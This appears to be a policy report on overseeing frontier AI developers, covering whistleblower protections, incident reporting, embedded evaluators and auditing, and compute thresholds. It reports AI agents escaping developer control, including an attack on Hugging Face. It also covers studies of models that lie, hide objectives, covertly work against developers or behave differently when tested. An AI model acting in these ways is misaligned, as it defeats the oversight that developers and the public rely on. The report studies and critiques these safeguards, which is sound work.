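In May, the OpenAI team would have found it easier to claim a breach of the framework than a specific danger of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. An agent that reaches the internet is worrying, but an employee would struggle to connect it to a specific danger on that scale.

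California's general whistleblower law still protects employees outside the covered group when they report violations of the law to a government agency. SB 53 expressly preserves their right to report breaches of its own rules, but it does not protect them for reporting a danger that breaks no rule. This is a serious omission because developers write much of what they are required to follow.

A covered employee can report a problem to the state Attorney General, a federal authority, a superior, or a covered colleague with the power to investigate or fix it. The list leaves out the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the companies' own incident reports.

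Large developers must also run an internal channel for anonymous reports. The company has to send monthly updates on its investigation to the person who made the report, and share the reports with its officers and directors every quarter, leaving out anyone a report accuses. An internal report can get a problem fixed quickly, but the authorities won't learn of it unless someone also informs them.

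The law's remedies are stronger than its coverage. An employee who sues over retaliation must show that the disclosure probably contributed to it. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have acted the same way for legitimate reasons. A court can order the company to stop the retaliation while the case continues, and an appeal does not suspend that order. The court can also award legal fees to an employee who wins.

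The engrossed Illinois bill copies most of California's protections and also lets employees report to the state's emergency agency. It lacks California's rules on legal fees, burden of proof and court orders, and expressly creates no private right to sue. An employee facing retaliation would have to rely mainly on the state's general Whistleblower Act. According to Tam, Connecticut has a narrower law focused on internal reporting and whistleblower protection.

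Confidentiality agreements are a familiar obstacle to whistleblowing. In May 2024 Vox reported that departing OpenAI staff risked losing shares they had already earned if they did not sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI then said it would not enforce these promises. SB 53 bars contracts that stop covered employees from making protected disclosures, but it covers only disclosures to the people and authorities it lists. An agreement could still bind someone who wanted to warn a journalist, a customer or the public.

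Some secrecy is reasonable, because publishing a test result on biological weapons could help an attacker. But employees also give general warnings. The California complaint quotes current and former OpenAI staff on a "meaningful risk" of catastrophic loss of control in the very near term. SB 53's special protection does not cover such statements when they are made in public.

The EU protects more people than California does, but fewer kinds of disclosure. Its Whistleblower Directive covers contractors, former staff and job applicants as well as employees, and has applied to breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. It can protect someone who goes public, for instance if the authorities have failed to act or the danger is imminent. But the directive covers only reports of breaches of the law, while California also protects warnings about dangers that may not break any law.

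高 reports that the AI Office has opened a confidential reporting tool for people who work with AI providers. The office has separate channels for complaints from the public and from companies that build on a provider's model. An engineer in San Francisco could send the AI Office a tip, but European law might do little to stop an American employer from dismissing her.

### What happens to the reports

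The developer decides whether an incident meets the definition, and it usually holds the only evidence anyone could use to challenge that decision. Members of the public can also report incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services, which must review developers' reports but only "may" review the public's. Hugging Face could have filed a report as a member of the public on 16 July, though without naming the model or the company responsible.

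According to Mission Local, the outside investigators whom OpenAI let in after the attack agreed not to examine whether the company had acted appropriately on what it knew and when. An authority would need that information to decide whether a report was late.

Companies also have a reason to interpret the definition narrowly. OpenAI told the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, according to the complaint. The state then used that number against OpenAI in court. The complaint also accuses OpenAI of withholding details of the full set of incidents. In CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, OpenAI replied that it had worked constructively with the office and that every major AI lab had found the same problem.

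US aviation gives people a stronger incentive to report than SB 53 does. Since 1976, pilots and others have been able to report confidentially to a system run by NASA, and the FAA generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that they report within ten days. SB 53 offers developers confidentiality but doesn't waive penalties. Waiving them for AI companies would be harder to justify, because a company that neglected its monitoring could escape the consequences by filing a report.

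California's public records exemption for summaries of internal risks also covers incident reports and whistleblower reports. The legislature reasoned that publishing them could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. Illinois has similar exemptions. Secrecy may make companies more candid, but it also prevents customers and researchers from noticing that a company has reported nothing, or that several companies have had the same failure.

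From 1 January 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must report every year on the incidents it has reviewed, and the Attorney General must do the same for whistleblower reports. California law therefore did not require any count by early December 2026. Illinois has until January 2029 to publish its first report on incidents. These official reports would help a little, but they will contain only anonymised, combined information. The figure of more than 80 in the complaint is not a count of SB 53 filings, and most of those cases may never have met the Act's definition.

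Officials also have to read the reports they receive. If they received a short, plain statement, they would not have to read the raw logs of an attack, but they would need technical staff to judge whether the statement was accurate. SB 53 sets no staffing level for this work and charges developers no fee to fund it, while Illinois and New York make large developers share the cost of administering their laws.

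Singer, Ziosi and colleagues say that one choice California must make early is how to sort incident information, and that the state still has to ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents. Widening the definition to include near misses would bring in more information, but would also give officials more to read. In Europe, by March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight member states had told the Commission which national office would be their single contact point for AI supervision. A developer that needed to alert national authorities as well as the AI Office might not have known whom to contact.

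## Outside audits and evaluations

An official who receives an incident report usually has little to compare it with. An outside auditor can examine the developer's evidence. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that the most capable AI systems get less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products, company accounts or food supply chains. They think publishing more documents won't solve this, because many of the details are rightly confidential and need an expert to interpret them. Several of the paper's 48 authors work at METR, Apollo Research or Transluce, which all evaluate AI models, so their employers could gain from the auditing they recommend.

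### Testing, checking and verifying

Suppose a developer says its filter stops 99 per cent of requests for help with making pathogens more dangerous. An outsider can test the model by sending it such requests and counting how many get a useful answer. She can check the company's practices, such as whether the filter runs on every product and who has permission to switch it off. She can also ask for the data behind the 99 per cent figure to verify the claim.

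These jobs reveal different faults. The public product might pass a test while staff use an unfiltered version of the model inside the company. Staff might follow every procedure, yet a determined user could still get round the filter. The figure might be correct but based on requests that were easy to spot.

Until recently, outside evaluators often tested only the finished model, shortly before its release, according to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Apollo points out that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. They also miss risks that depend on the company as much as on the model, such as gaps in the company's monitoring of the places where it runs agents. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to examine the whole organisation, including its computing hardware,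 its information security and how it makes safety decisions.

In the spring of 2026, METR verified claims in the part of Anthropic's February risk report that deals with models automating AI research. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the reviewers used evidence that the public could not see: a version of the report with five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public one, a draft of the company's internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions.

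Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes building assessments around such claims, which would give evaluators something definite to verify or falsify. But the company writes the claims, so an auditor who checks only those may never examine a danger the company left out.

### The steps of an audit

An auditor first needs a standard. A financial auditor compares a company's accounts with accounting rules. Brundage and colleagues suggest comparing an AI company's practices with its own safety policies, the regulations that apply to it, and industry best practice. A company's policies are the easiest of these to find and may be the least demanding. Industry standards are still so undeveloped that the Accord's signatories are due to hire auditors a month before they must adopt minimum standards.

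The auditor and the company then agree on which models, risks and dates the audit covers. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, for example, assessed agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally between 16 February and 16 March. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) note in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* that the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack had seven questions, agreed with OpenAI beforehand. A fixed list keeps the work manageable but can exclude the most awkward question, which here was whether OpenAI had acted properly on what it knew.

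Next the company provides access. At OpenAI the investigators could not query the main model involved in the attack. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last of their three visits, after pointing out gaps in the data, Reuters reported.

The auditor then runs tests, reads records and interviews staff. She writes down her findings, how sure she is of them and what she could not examine. The company can reply before publication. Brundage and colleagues think it should be able to correct factual errors without influencing the conclusions.

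OpenAI's feedback went beyond factual errors and led the investigators to edit their report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone. They stood by their findings but said the risk of deterring developers from inviting evaluators in after serious incidents affected how they drafted, edited and redacted the report. An auditor with a legal right to enter the company would have less reason to worry about this risk.

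Brundage and colleagues suggest publishing a summary or redacted version of the report. The company's board and executives would receive the full version, as would regulators in some cases.

The findings can go out of date within days or weeks because developers keep changing their models and the software around them. The paper recommends that each finding include the conditions under which it holds and expire when those conditions change. A major release or serious incident should trigger a new review.

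METR (2026) published an updated review of Anthropic's report that accounted for changes Anthropic was expected to make. METR promised to update the review again if the final changes materially affected its opinions. Publishing such reviews can embarrass a company, but METR has no power to order a correction.

### What each level of access can establish

An auditor's conclusions depend on what the company lets her see.

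| Access | What the auditor can do | What this can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries only | Send requests and read the replies | That a failure happens, and roughly how often it happens in tests | Why it happens, and whether unreleased versions do the same |
| Internal signals | See word probabilities, activity in the model's inner layers, or its written reasoning | Signs that a reply is false or that someone has tampered with it | Whether those signs also reveal new kinds of deception |
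| Weights | Run and retrain a copy | What the model can do without its safeguards | How the company uses the model |
| Documents and logs | Read test records, incident logs and decisions | Whether the company followed its own rules | Whatever nobody wrote down |
| Staff | Interview people in private | Where the records are incomplete, and which warnings managers dismissed | Statements that nobody can confirm |

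Auditors can find much more when they have more access. Goyal and colleagues cite an exercise in which one team had a model's weights and training data and uncovered the model's hidden objective, while a team limited to ordinary queries did not.

Companies resist giving this much access because it could expose trade secrets and private data. Goyal and colleagues therefore measured how much the access helps an auditor and whether other resources can replace it. They trained small neural networks, which they call probes, to do the auditor's job. They varied how deep into the model a probe had access, how many queries it could use, and how large it was, which they call compute. They ran every combination 64 times on each of three tasks.

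In the first task, the probe estimated the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups of people. The researchers trained 1,650 small models with different gaps. A larger probe reduced the average error by 0.02 to 0.10, while giving the probe access to the model's internals reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. More queries also reduced the error by 0.04 to 0.10, as long as the probe was fairly large. These results are to be expected because the gap is a property of the model's outputs, which an auditor can see from outside.

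Access mattered more when the developer might be cheating. In the second task, the developer sometimes answered the auditor's query with the model's response to a different input, and the probe had to detect when this happened. The researchers scored the probe by how often it ranked a random manipulated response as more suspicious than a random honest one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

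A probe given only the model's final prediction scored about 0.5, however many queries it had. Access to the raw score behind the prediction added 0.08 on average, and access to the model's inner layers added about 0.11 more, so even full access averaged only about 0.7. An auditor who gets only answers from a company's server can't easily tell whether they came from the right input.

The third task was to detect lies by four language models with openly available weights. The probe scored 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts and no access to the inner layers, and 0.92 with only 100 transcripts and access to the layer closest to the output. With 3,000 transcripts and access to that layer, it scored 0.98. Access to deeper layers added almost nothing on average, so an auditor might get most of the benefit from access to a small part of the model.

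These high scores were for one kind of lie, in which a prompt told the model to deceive. On kinds of lie absent from the probe's training data, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67, even with full access and the most data. In one of these settings, where a model changes its answer under pressure, the probe performed at around chance on two of the models. More training data often made results on new kinds of lie slightly worse, perhaps because the probe had overfitted to the kinds it was trained on.

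The first two tasks used tiny models with five input features, so the numbers won't carry over to a frontier model. The paper's trade-off maps also show the best of the 64 runs, judged on the test data, which overstates how well the probes perform. The experiments did not cover access to documents or staff, which an auditor needs to check a company's practices. Still, the results are a good reason to decide what an audit is for before arguing about access.

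### How much confidence an audit gives

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to tell readers how much they can trust an audit. As the levels rise, the auditor relies less on information from the company, makes fewer assumptions, and moves from assessing mostly a particular system to examining the company as a whole.

| Level | What the paper says about it |
|---|---|
| AAL-1 | The peak of current practice, and a baseline for frontier AI generally |
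| AAL-2 | More non-public information and less reliance on the company's statements; a near-term goal for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 | Not yet feasible, technically or organisationally |
| AAL-4 | Not yet feasible; the auditor could rule out significant deception by the company |

On this scale, auditors cannot yet rule out that a determined company has deceived them. The paper calls on governments, philanthropists and developers to fund research on the two highest levels, so that audits at those levels are available when needed.

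Even if the company is completely honest, statistics limit what a test can show. Suppose an auditor runs a test *n* times and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is *p* and the runs are independent, the chance of *n* clean runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the highest failure rate she can't rule out at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. When *n* is large, that rate is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

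3,000 clean runs rule out only failure rates above 0.1 per cent. If customers ran the model a million times a day, a rate just below that limit would mean nearly 1,000 failures daily. The auditor would need three million clean runs to lower the limit to one in a million.

Besides independence, the formula assumes that the runs resemble real use and that the auditor recognises every failure. All three assumptions often fail. If she runs 30 prompts 100 times each, she has 3,000 runs, but if the outcome depends almost entirely on the prompt, they amount to only about 30 independent trials and the limit is close to 10 per cent. If her scoring catches only half of the failures, the limit doubles.

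Attackers search for a prompt that works and reuse it, so a failure that almost never appears in random tests can become common. Models may also behave differently when they detect a test. If the developer later changes the model, the earlier results may be weak evidence about the new version.

A confirmed failure is easier to interpret than a set of tests that finds no failures. If a model gives a tester working instructions for a weapon in even one of 3,000 runs, that is enough to show that its safeguards can fail.

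### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Some of the best evidence on auditor independence comes from factories in Gujarat, India. Plants that could pollute heavily had to submit yearly environmental audits, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's pollution regulator to test a different arrangement, and reported the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

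The experiment covered 473 plants over two years. The researchers randomly chose about half of them, assigned each an auditor at random, and paid the auditor a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent staff revisited some of the plants to repeat the auditor's measurements. In the second year, these auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate. The other plants kept hiring and paying their own auditors.

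Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for particles in their smoke. The repeat measurements showed that the true share was 59 per cent. Many of the auditors' readings were just below the limit. Auditors in the new system were 80 per cent less likely to falsely report a reading as compliant. The plants they audited then reduced their pollution by about 0.2 standard deviations, and the worst polluters made the largest cuts.

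Because the new system combined several changes, the experiment doesn't show how much each contributed. Smoke is also easier to audit than an AI model, because someone else can measure it again with the same instrument, whereas two competent, honest teams might disagree about how dangerous a model is.

But frontier developers choose their evaluators much as the plants in Gujarat chose their auditors. The safeguard in Anthropic's draft federal bill is a fee that doesn't depend on the result. That would probably have changed little in Gujarat, where a plant could hire a more lenient auditor the next time.

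Brundage and colleagues would require auditors to disclose their financial relationships and standardise their contracts, so that companies can't shop around for favourable terms. They also want waiting periods for people who move between auditors and developers, and an official "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw accreditation. Their model is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which supervises the auditors of companies listed in the United States. Such a body could do for AI audits what the repeat measurements did in Gujarat, if it has staff who can redo the work.

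### The dispute over publication

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei pledged that Anthropic would host embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a developer with continuing access to its models and staff. Sam Altman promised OpenAI would do the same and spoke of "employee-like access". Amodei said evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI agreed that they should have "editorial independence".

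But as recently as 5 October, a month later, both companies were privately seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, two people familiar with the talks told Reuters (*Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, 2026). The companies feared that evaluators might carry trade secrets to rivals. One of the sources said the measures under discussion included having employees watch the evaluators at work and barring evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time.

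Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods, criteria, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new firms while the two sides got to know each other. OpenAI said that it was not seeking to approve the full text of reports. It redacts confidential information as standard practice, and evaluators can say whether it made major redactions.

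The report relies on unnamed sources, one of whom said Anthropic's position had already softened by 8 October. But Anthropic's reply confirms that some evaluators needed its permission to publish. Reuters also saw an existing contract under which an evaluation firm could not publish confidential information without the developer's consent.

Companies are entitled to protect some secrets, but a fact that is valuable to a competitor can also be important for judging risk. For example, an evaluator may have to describe a new training method to explain that it encourages cheating. In a public letter signed by more than 200 researchers, evaluators asked for independent control of their findings, broad access and protection from retaliation.

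### Embedded evaluators so far

Anthropic's first partner was Faculty, the AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, but the details of Faculty's access were still unsettled on 18 September. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's.

A six-member METR team has Anthropic hardware, office space and access roughly equal to that of the company's own risk assessors, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Customer data, legally privileged information and the design of the models remain off limits. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions. METR may publicly question the redactions as long as it doesn't reveal what was redacted.

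Anthropic is developing three tiers of access for outside evaluators. Those in the lowest tier do narrow investigations and need approval to publish. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, started there by reviewing one chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. Evaluators in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval, though Anthropic can still redact what they write. METR is in the highest tier, which gives employee-like access and similar publication rights.

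OpenAI named its first four assessors on 16 November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. They would receive "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", as quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Their tasks are narrower than METR's at Anthropic:

| Assessor | Task at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice |
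| METR | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run |
| Transluce | Judge the quality and coverage of OpenAI's own tests of model behaviour |
| Goodfire | Analyse models' inner workings during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote to its announcement that METR's task was smaller than the one METR had proposed, as Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) pointed out. Apollo's job is more substantial, and a team of six will spend four months at the company. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) stresses that Apollo is allowed to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work.

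Apollo can't publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, but not of findings simply because they are unfavourable. In the blog post *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, which quotes these terms, thezvi welcomes the assessments but objects that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. If so, the programme mostly tests models and verifies claims, and doesn't examine the company's practices.

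The clearest evidence that OpenAI has not yet kept Altman's promise comes from Transluce, which wrote in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access was "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends and decides on any request for more access. Transluce takes no payment, keeps editorial control, and will publish which requests OpenAI refused.

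However, Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, and the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack was internal. The full findings, including those about internal models, will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

Other researchers criticised the lack of contact with staff. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors. It added that assessors can ask to speak to employees it has not already approved, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

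Three safety employees whom OpenAI had fired also said the company was retreating from the pledge. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been OpenAI's technical contact for the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack.

Transluce's pilot was to start in early December and last six weeks, so its results were not due before 2027. Transluce and OpenAI plan to follow it with a longer assessment and broader access early that year. That second round will show more clearly whether OpenAI means the pilots as a first step or as a substitute for what Altman promised.

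### Legal duties and the supply of auditors

All of these arrangements are voluntary, and either company could end them. Illinois will require developers to have independent audits every year from 2028, but if developers still choose and pay their auditors, the problem found in Gujarat remains.

California's new law AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors. The 2025 version of the bill would have made auditors enrol with the state's Government Operations Agency before doing any audit that state law requires, and would have let people report misconduct by enrolled auditors.

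A registry lets officials and customers see who the auditors are, and a way to report misconduct could discourage the worst auditors, but neither shows that an auditor is competent. Brundage and colleagues want an accreditation programme to do that, with different certificates for different specialities. A registry is also useful only if audits take place, and SB 53 does not require frontier developers to have them.

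The same few organisations currently do much of the outside auditing and evaluation. METR reviewed Anthropic's risk report, assessed agents at four developers, supplied two of the three Hugging Face investigators, and is now working with both Anthropic and OpenAI. A rule against serving two developers at once would reduce the risk of leaks, but METR would have to drop one of them or work with them at different times. An evaluator with few possible clients also has a strong reason not to offend any of them.

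The number of people needed is not enormous. If ten developers each had a team of six for four months a year, as in Apollo's pilot, that would take 20 person-years of work annually. But team members must understand how tests of frontier models go wrong, and ideally should not own shares in the company or have worked there recently. Developers also want to hire people with these skills.

More money may increase the supply of evaluators. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), which concedes that there is no settled way to fund independent evaluators. But Anthropic itself needs auditing, and Accenture earns fees by helping businesses use AI, so it has its own reasons to stay on good terms with developers. A levy on all large developers, paid into a common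 fund, would be closer to what worked in Gujarat.

AI agents could also do some of the reading. The Hugging Face investigators relied on them heavily because there was too much material for three people to read. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote afterwards that the agents' outputs were "often missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand".

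## Compute thresholds and reporting by cloud providers

An authority can only order an audit if it knows which companies to audit. Most frontier AI laws identify them by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) a company uses to train a model. Developers normally count this themselves. Cloud providers could check many of these figures because they know how many chips each customer used and for how long.

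### Why regulators look at compute

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) gives three reasons for regulating compute instead of data, algorithms or finished models. A large training run is hard to hide because it takes place in buildings full of specialised chips that use a great deal of electricity. Governments can restrict who gets the chips, and officials can express the amount of computation as a number.

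*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024) points out that a few cloud companies, mainly Amazon, Microsoft and Google, own most of the data centres outside China that can train large models. Most AI development runs on chips rented from such companies, so a government could learn a lot about it by questioning those three.

Officials can also act on compute before a model is trained, because developers plan their training compute in advance. By contrast, nobody can test whether a model helps with a biological weapon until the model exists. A high threshold exempts most of the industry, since only a few companies can carry out frontier training runs, and only once or twice a year, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025).

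### Estimating training compute

For a standard language model, a simple formula gives a good estimate:

C ≈ 6ND

C is the training compute, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model), and D is the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. For each token, the computer does roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter to make a prediction, then about four more operations per parameter to work out how to adjust the parameters. The total is about six operations per parameter for each token.

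A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens needs about 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations, which is above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ and below California's 10²⁶. Meta's Llama 3.1-405B is about this size, and Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, estimates its training compute at 3.8 × 10²⁵.

Developers can also start from the hardware. They multiply the number of chips by the seconds of use, the chip's peak speed and the share of that speed it actually reaches. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) work through an example with Nvidia's H100 chip, which can do 989 trillion operations per second, and assume that it reaches 50 per cent of that. On those figures, a cluster of 16,000 H100s would need the following times:

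| Training compute | Days on 16,000 H100s |
|---|---|
| 10²⁵ (EU threshold) | 15 |
| 3.6 × 10²⁵ (the example above) | 53 |
| 10²⁶ (California threshold) | 146 |

The Commission accepts either method if the developer believes its estimate is accurate to within 30 per cent. A developer that honestly estimates 8 × 10²⁴ could therefore be over the threshold, at 1.04 × 10²⁵.

The result also depends on which compute the developer counts. The Commission generally wants developers to count all the compute that contributed to the model's capabilities. If a developer generates 100 private training examples and keeps the best ten, it must count the compute used to generate all 100. It can leave out compute used for safety tests and failed experiments.

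### How the EU applies its threshold

A developer that plans to sell a model in the EU must estimate its compute before the main training run. If it expects to pass 10²⁵ floating-point operations, it must notify the Commission within two weeks and include the estimate and the method behind it. If it expects to stay below, it must keep monitoring its compute use, because later training by the same developer counts towards the total.

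A model that passes the threshold is presumed to pose systemic risk, but its developer can try to rebut this in its notification. The developer has to show that the model falls short of the most advanced models, for instance with actual or forecast test results. Promising good safeguards doesn't help, since in the Commission's view a model with safeguards still has risks that its developer must manage. The duties apply while the Commission considers the argument. If the Commission accepts it, the duties end, but the developer must notify again if the facts change substantially.

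The Commission can also designate a model that the developer has not reported, and can fine the developer for failing to report it. It can designate a model trained with less than 10²⁵ floating-point operations if the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. Under *Article 52* of the Act, as published online by the European Commission, a developer can ask the Commission to reconsider such a designation after six months if it gives new reasons.

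According to the law firm Slaughter and May, a company that modifies someone else's model generally becomes responsible as a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. A business that adapts a large model to answer customer emails would use far less than that.

These thresholds all rely on the developer's own compute figure. Ansari found that the EU, the United States and Britain all lacked an independent technical way to verify reported compute or to find out whether a developer had reported every training run. California doesn't require developers to file a notification.

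### How many models exceed the thresholds

The main thresholds differ by factors of ten or more:

| Rule | Threshold | Effect | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU guidelines | 10²³, if the model generates language, or images or video from text | Usually counts as a general-purpose model | In use, not legally binding |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | Presumed to pose systemic risk | In force |
| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ | Frontier model | In force |
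| President Biden's 2023 order on AI | 10²⁶ | Developer had to report to the government | Revoked in January 2025 |

By mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 models from 12 developers that were trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and another 22 models that might have been. Only two had an estimate above 10²⁶ FLOP: xAI's Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10²⁶, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, at a more speculative 1.5 × 10²⁶. Several others, including OpenAI's o3, had no numerical estimate. The true number of models above each threshold is almost certainly higher now.

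Epoch AI considered only nine of its 33 compute estimates precise. Where developers disclosed too little, it often inferred compute from test scores, a method that was off by a factor of 2.2 on average when checked against known figures. The AI Act requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk, which would help, but the Commission appears not to have done so by early December 2026.

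The EU's threshold dates from 2023, and many more models will cross it. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that observers expected tens of models to cross it within months. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed it by the end of 2028. Compute for frontier models has doubled about every six months. At that rate, 20 months after a threshold is set at the frontier, frontier models use about ten times that much compute.

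The Commission can raise the threshold without new legislation. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that France and Germany wanted it to do so to ease the burden on local firms, and that experts including Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision. As of 27 July 2026, the threshold in the European Commission's *Article 51* was still 10²⁵. Epoch AI's list includes two models from the French developer Mistral, and a tenfold increase would have exempted both.

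Developers could rebut the presumption of systemic risk for some of the models that exceed the AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. The Act compares a model with the most advanced ones at the time, so the developer of a model just above the threshold has a stronger case each year. But the Commission would have to assess each rebuttal, and raising the threshold would spare its staff that work.

### What a cloud provider can see

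Cloud providers bill by use, so they already know which chips a customer rented, how many, for how long, and how much power the chips drew. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), by Heim and colleagues, argues that governments should use these companies as intermediaries that could keep records, verify developers' claims, protect models from theft and help enforce the rules.

Suppose a customer rents 16,000 H100s for 53 days, which the provider records as about 20 million chip-hours. Even if every chip ran at 989 trillion operations per second throughout, the job would use at most 7.2 × 10²⁵ operations. The provider could therefore tell California, without opening the customer's files, that this job alone stayed below the threshold.

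An H100 runs about twice as fast with less precise 8-bit numbers, and the Commission counts every operation equally, whatever its precision. Assuming 8-bit numbers, the ceiling on the job's compute rises to about 1.4 × 10²⁶ operations, and the provider could no longer rule out that the job had crossed California's threshold.

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023), by Egan and Heim, proposes that providers add up each customer's chip-hours and issue warnings at set fractions of the legal limit. On the cluster above, a warning at half of 10²⁶ operations would come on day 73.

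Chip-hours don't show what a customer is computing, so a provider would also look at patterns of use. Ansari reports that software examining power, network traffic and chip activity identified AI training with 95 per cent accuracy across ten kinds of model. Software this accurate would still raise many false alarms if training jobs were rare. If 100 of a provider's 10,000 jobs were AI training, and the software was right 95 per cent of the time on both kinds of job, it would flag 95 training jobs and 495 others. Checking only the largest jobs would reduce the number of false alarms.

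The 95 per cent figure also comes from settings where customers were not trying to hide anything. Training spread over many sites could weaken detection further.

Egan and Heim propose that cloud providers identify their large customers, much as banks must. Providers would record who owns or controls each customer and what it plans to do. They would review a customer again if it bought far more computing power than its project needed, or if it said it would only run models but seemed to be training one. They would also share signs of evasion with one another and report high-risk customers to the government.

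Cloud providers can't tell from identity checks and billing records whether a model is dangerous. Some also have a financial stake in the developers they would report on. Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic, and Microsoft has invested in OpenAI.

### US proposals on customer identification

American rules on identifying cloud customers have mostly remained proposals. In January 2021, President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to make US cloud providers verify the identity of foreign account holders. According to the law firm Arnold & Porter (2024), President Biden's 2023 order extended the checks to foreign resellers and called for reports on foreign customers who train large models.

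Commerce proposed a rule to implement both orders on 29 January 2024. A provider would have had to report any transaction it knew could let a foreign customer train a large model with capabilities useful for malicious hacking. The definition of knowledge quoted in Gibson Dunn's *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements* could cover a provider that deliberately avoided finding out.

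Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, which removed the basis for the reports on AI training but left Trump's own 2021 order in place. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, which draws on a March 2025 copy of the rule, lists it as proposed and not enacted.

Even if Commerce finalised the rule, it would cover only foreign customers. OpenAI or Anthropic could rent any amount of computing power from an American provider without the provider having to report it. The rule would help the government find out whether a foreign rival was training a frontier model on American computers, but it would do little to help enforce laws such as SB 53 against American developers.

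The Remote Access Security Act has a similar focus. US export controls restrict sales of advanced chips to some countries, but they don't generally stop a company there from renting the same chips over the internet. The bill would let the Commerce Department control such access. The House passed it by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, Crowell & Moring reported. It was still awaiting a Senate vote on 30 July, according to Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility* (2026). IAPS's policy brief *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* argues that the Senate version defines cloud infrastructure too narrowly.

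The bill leaves the details to later regulations, but it might indirectly require customer checks, because providers could hardly refuse forbidden customers without first identifying them. Providers already face some risk from what they know about a customer's plans. Kharon reported that when Commerce dropped an earlier set of chip rules in 2025, it warned that cloud services for Chinese companies' models might need a licence if the provider knew of a link to military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction.

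### Efficient training and small models

Developers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same compute. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, reported that its V3 model used 37 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The formula gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the EU threshold. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a version of V3 with relatively little extra training, and reported that it performed about as well as OpenAI's o1 on several mathematics and programming tests. Epoch AI thinks training o1 probably took more than 10²⁵ operations.

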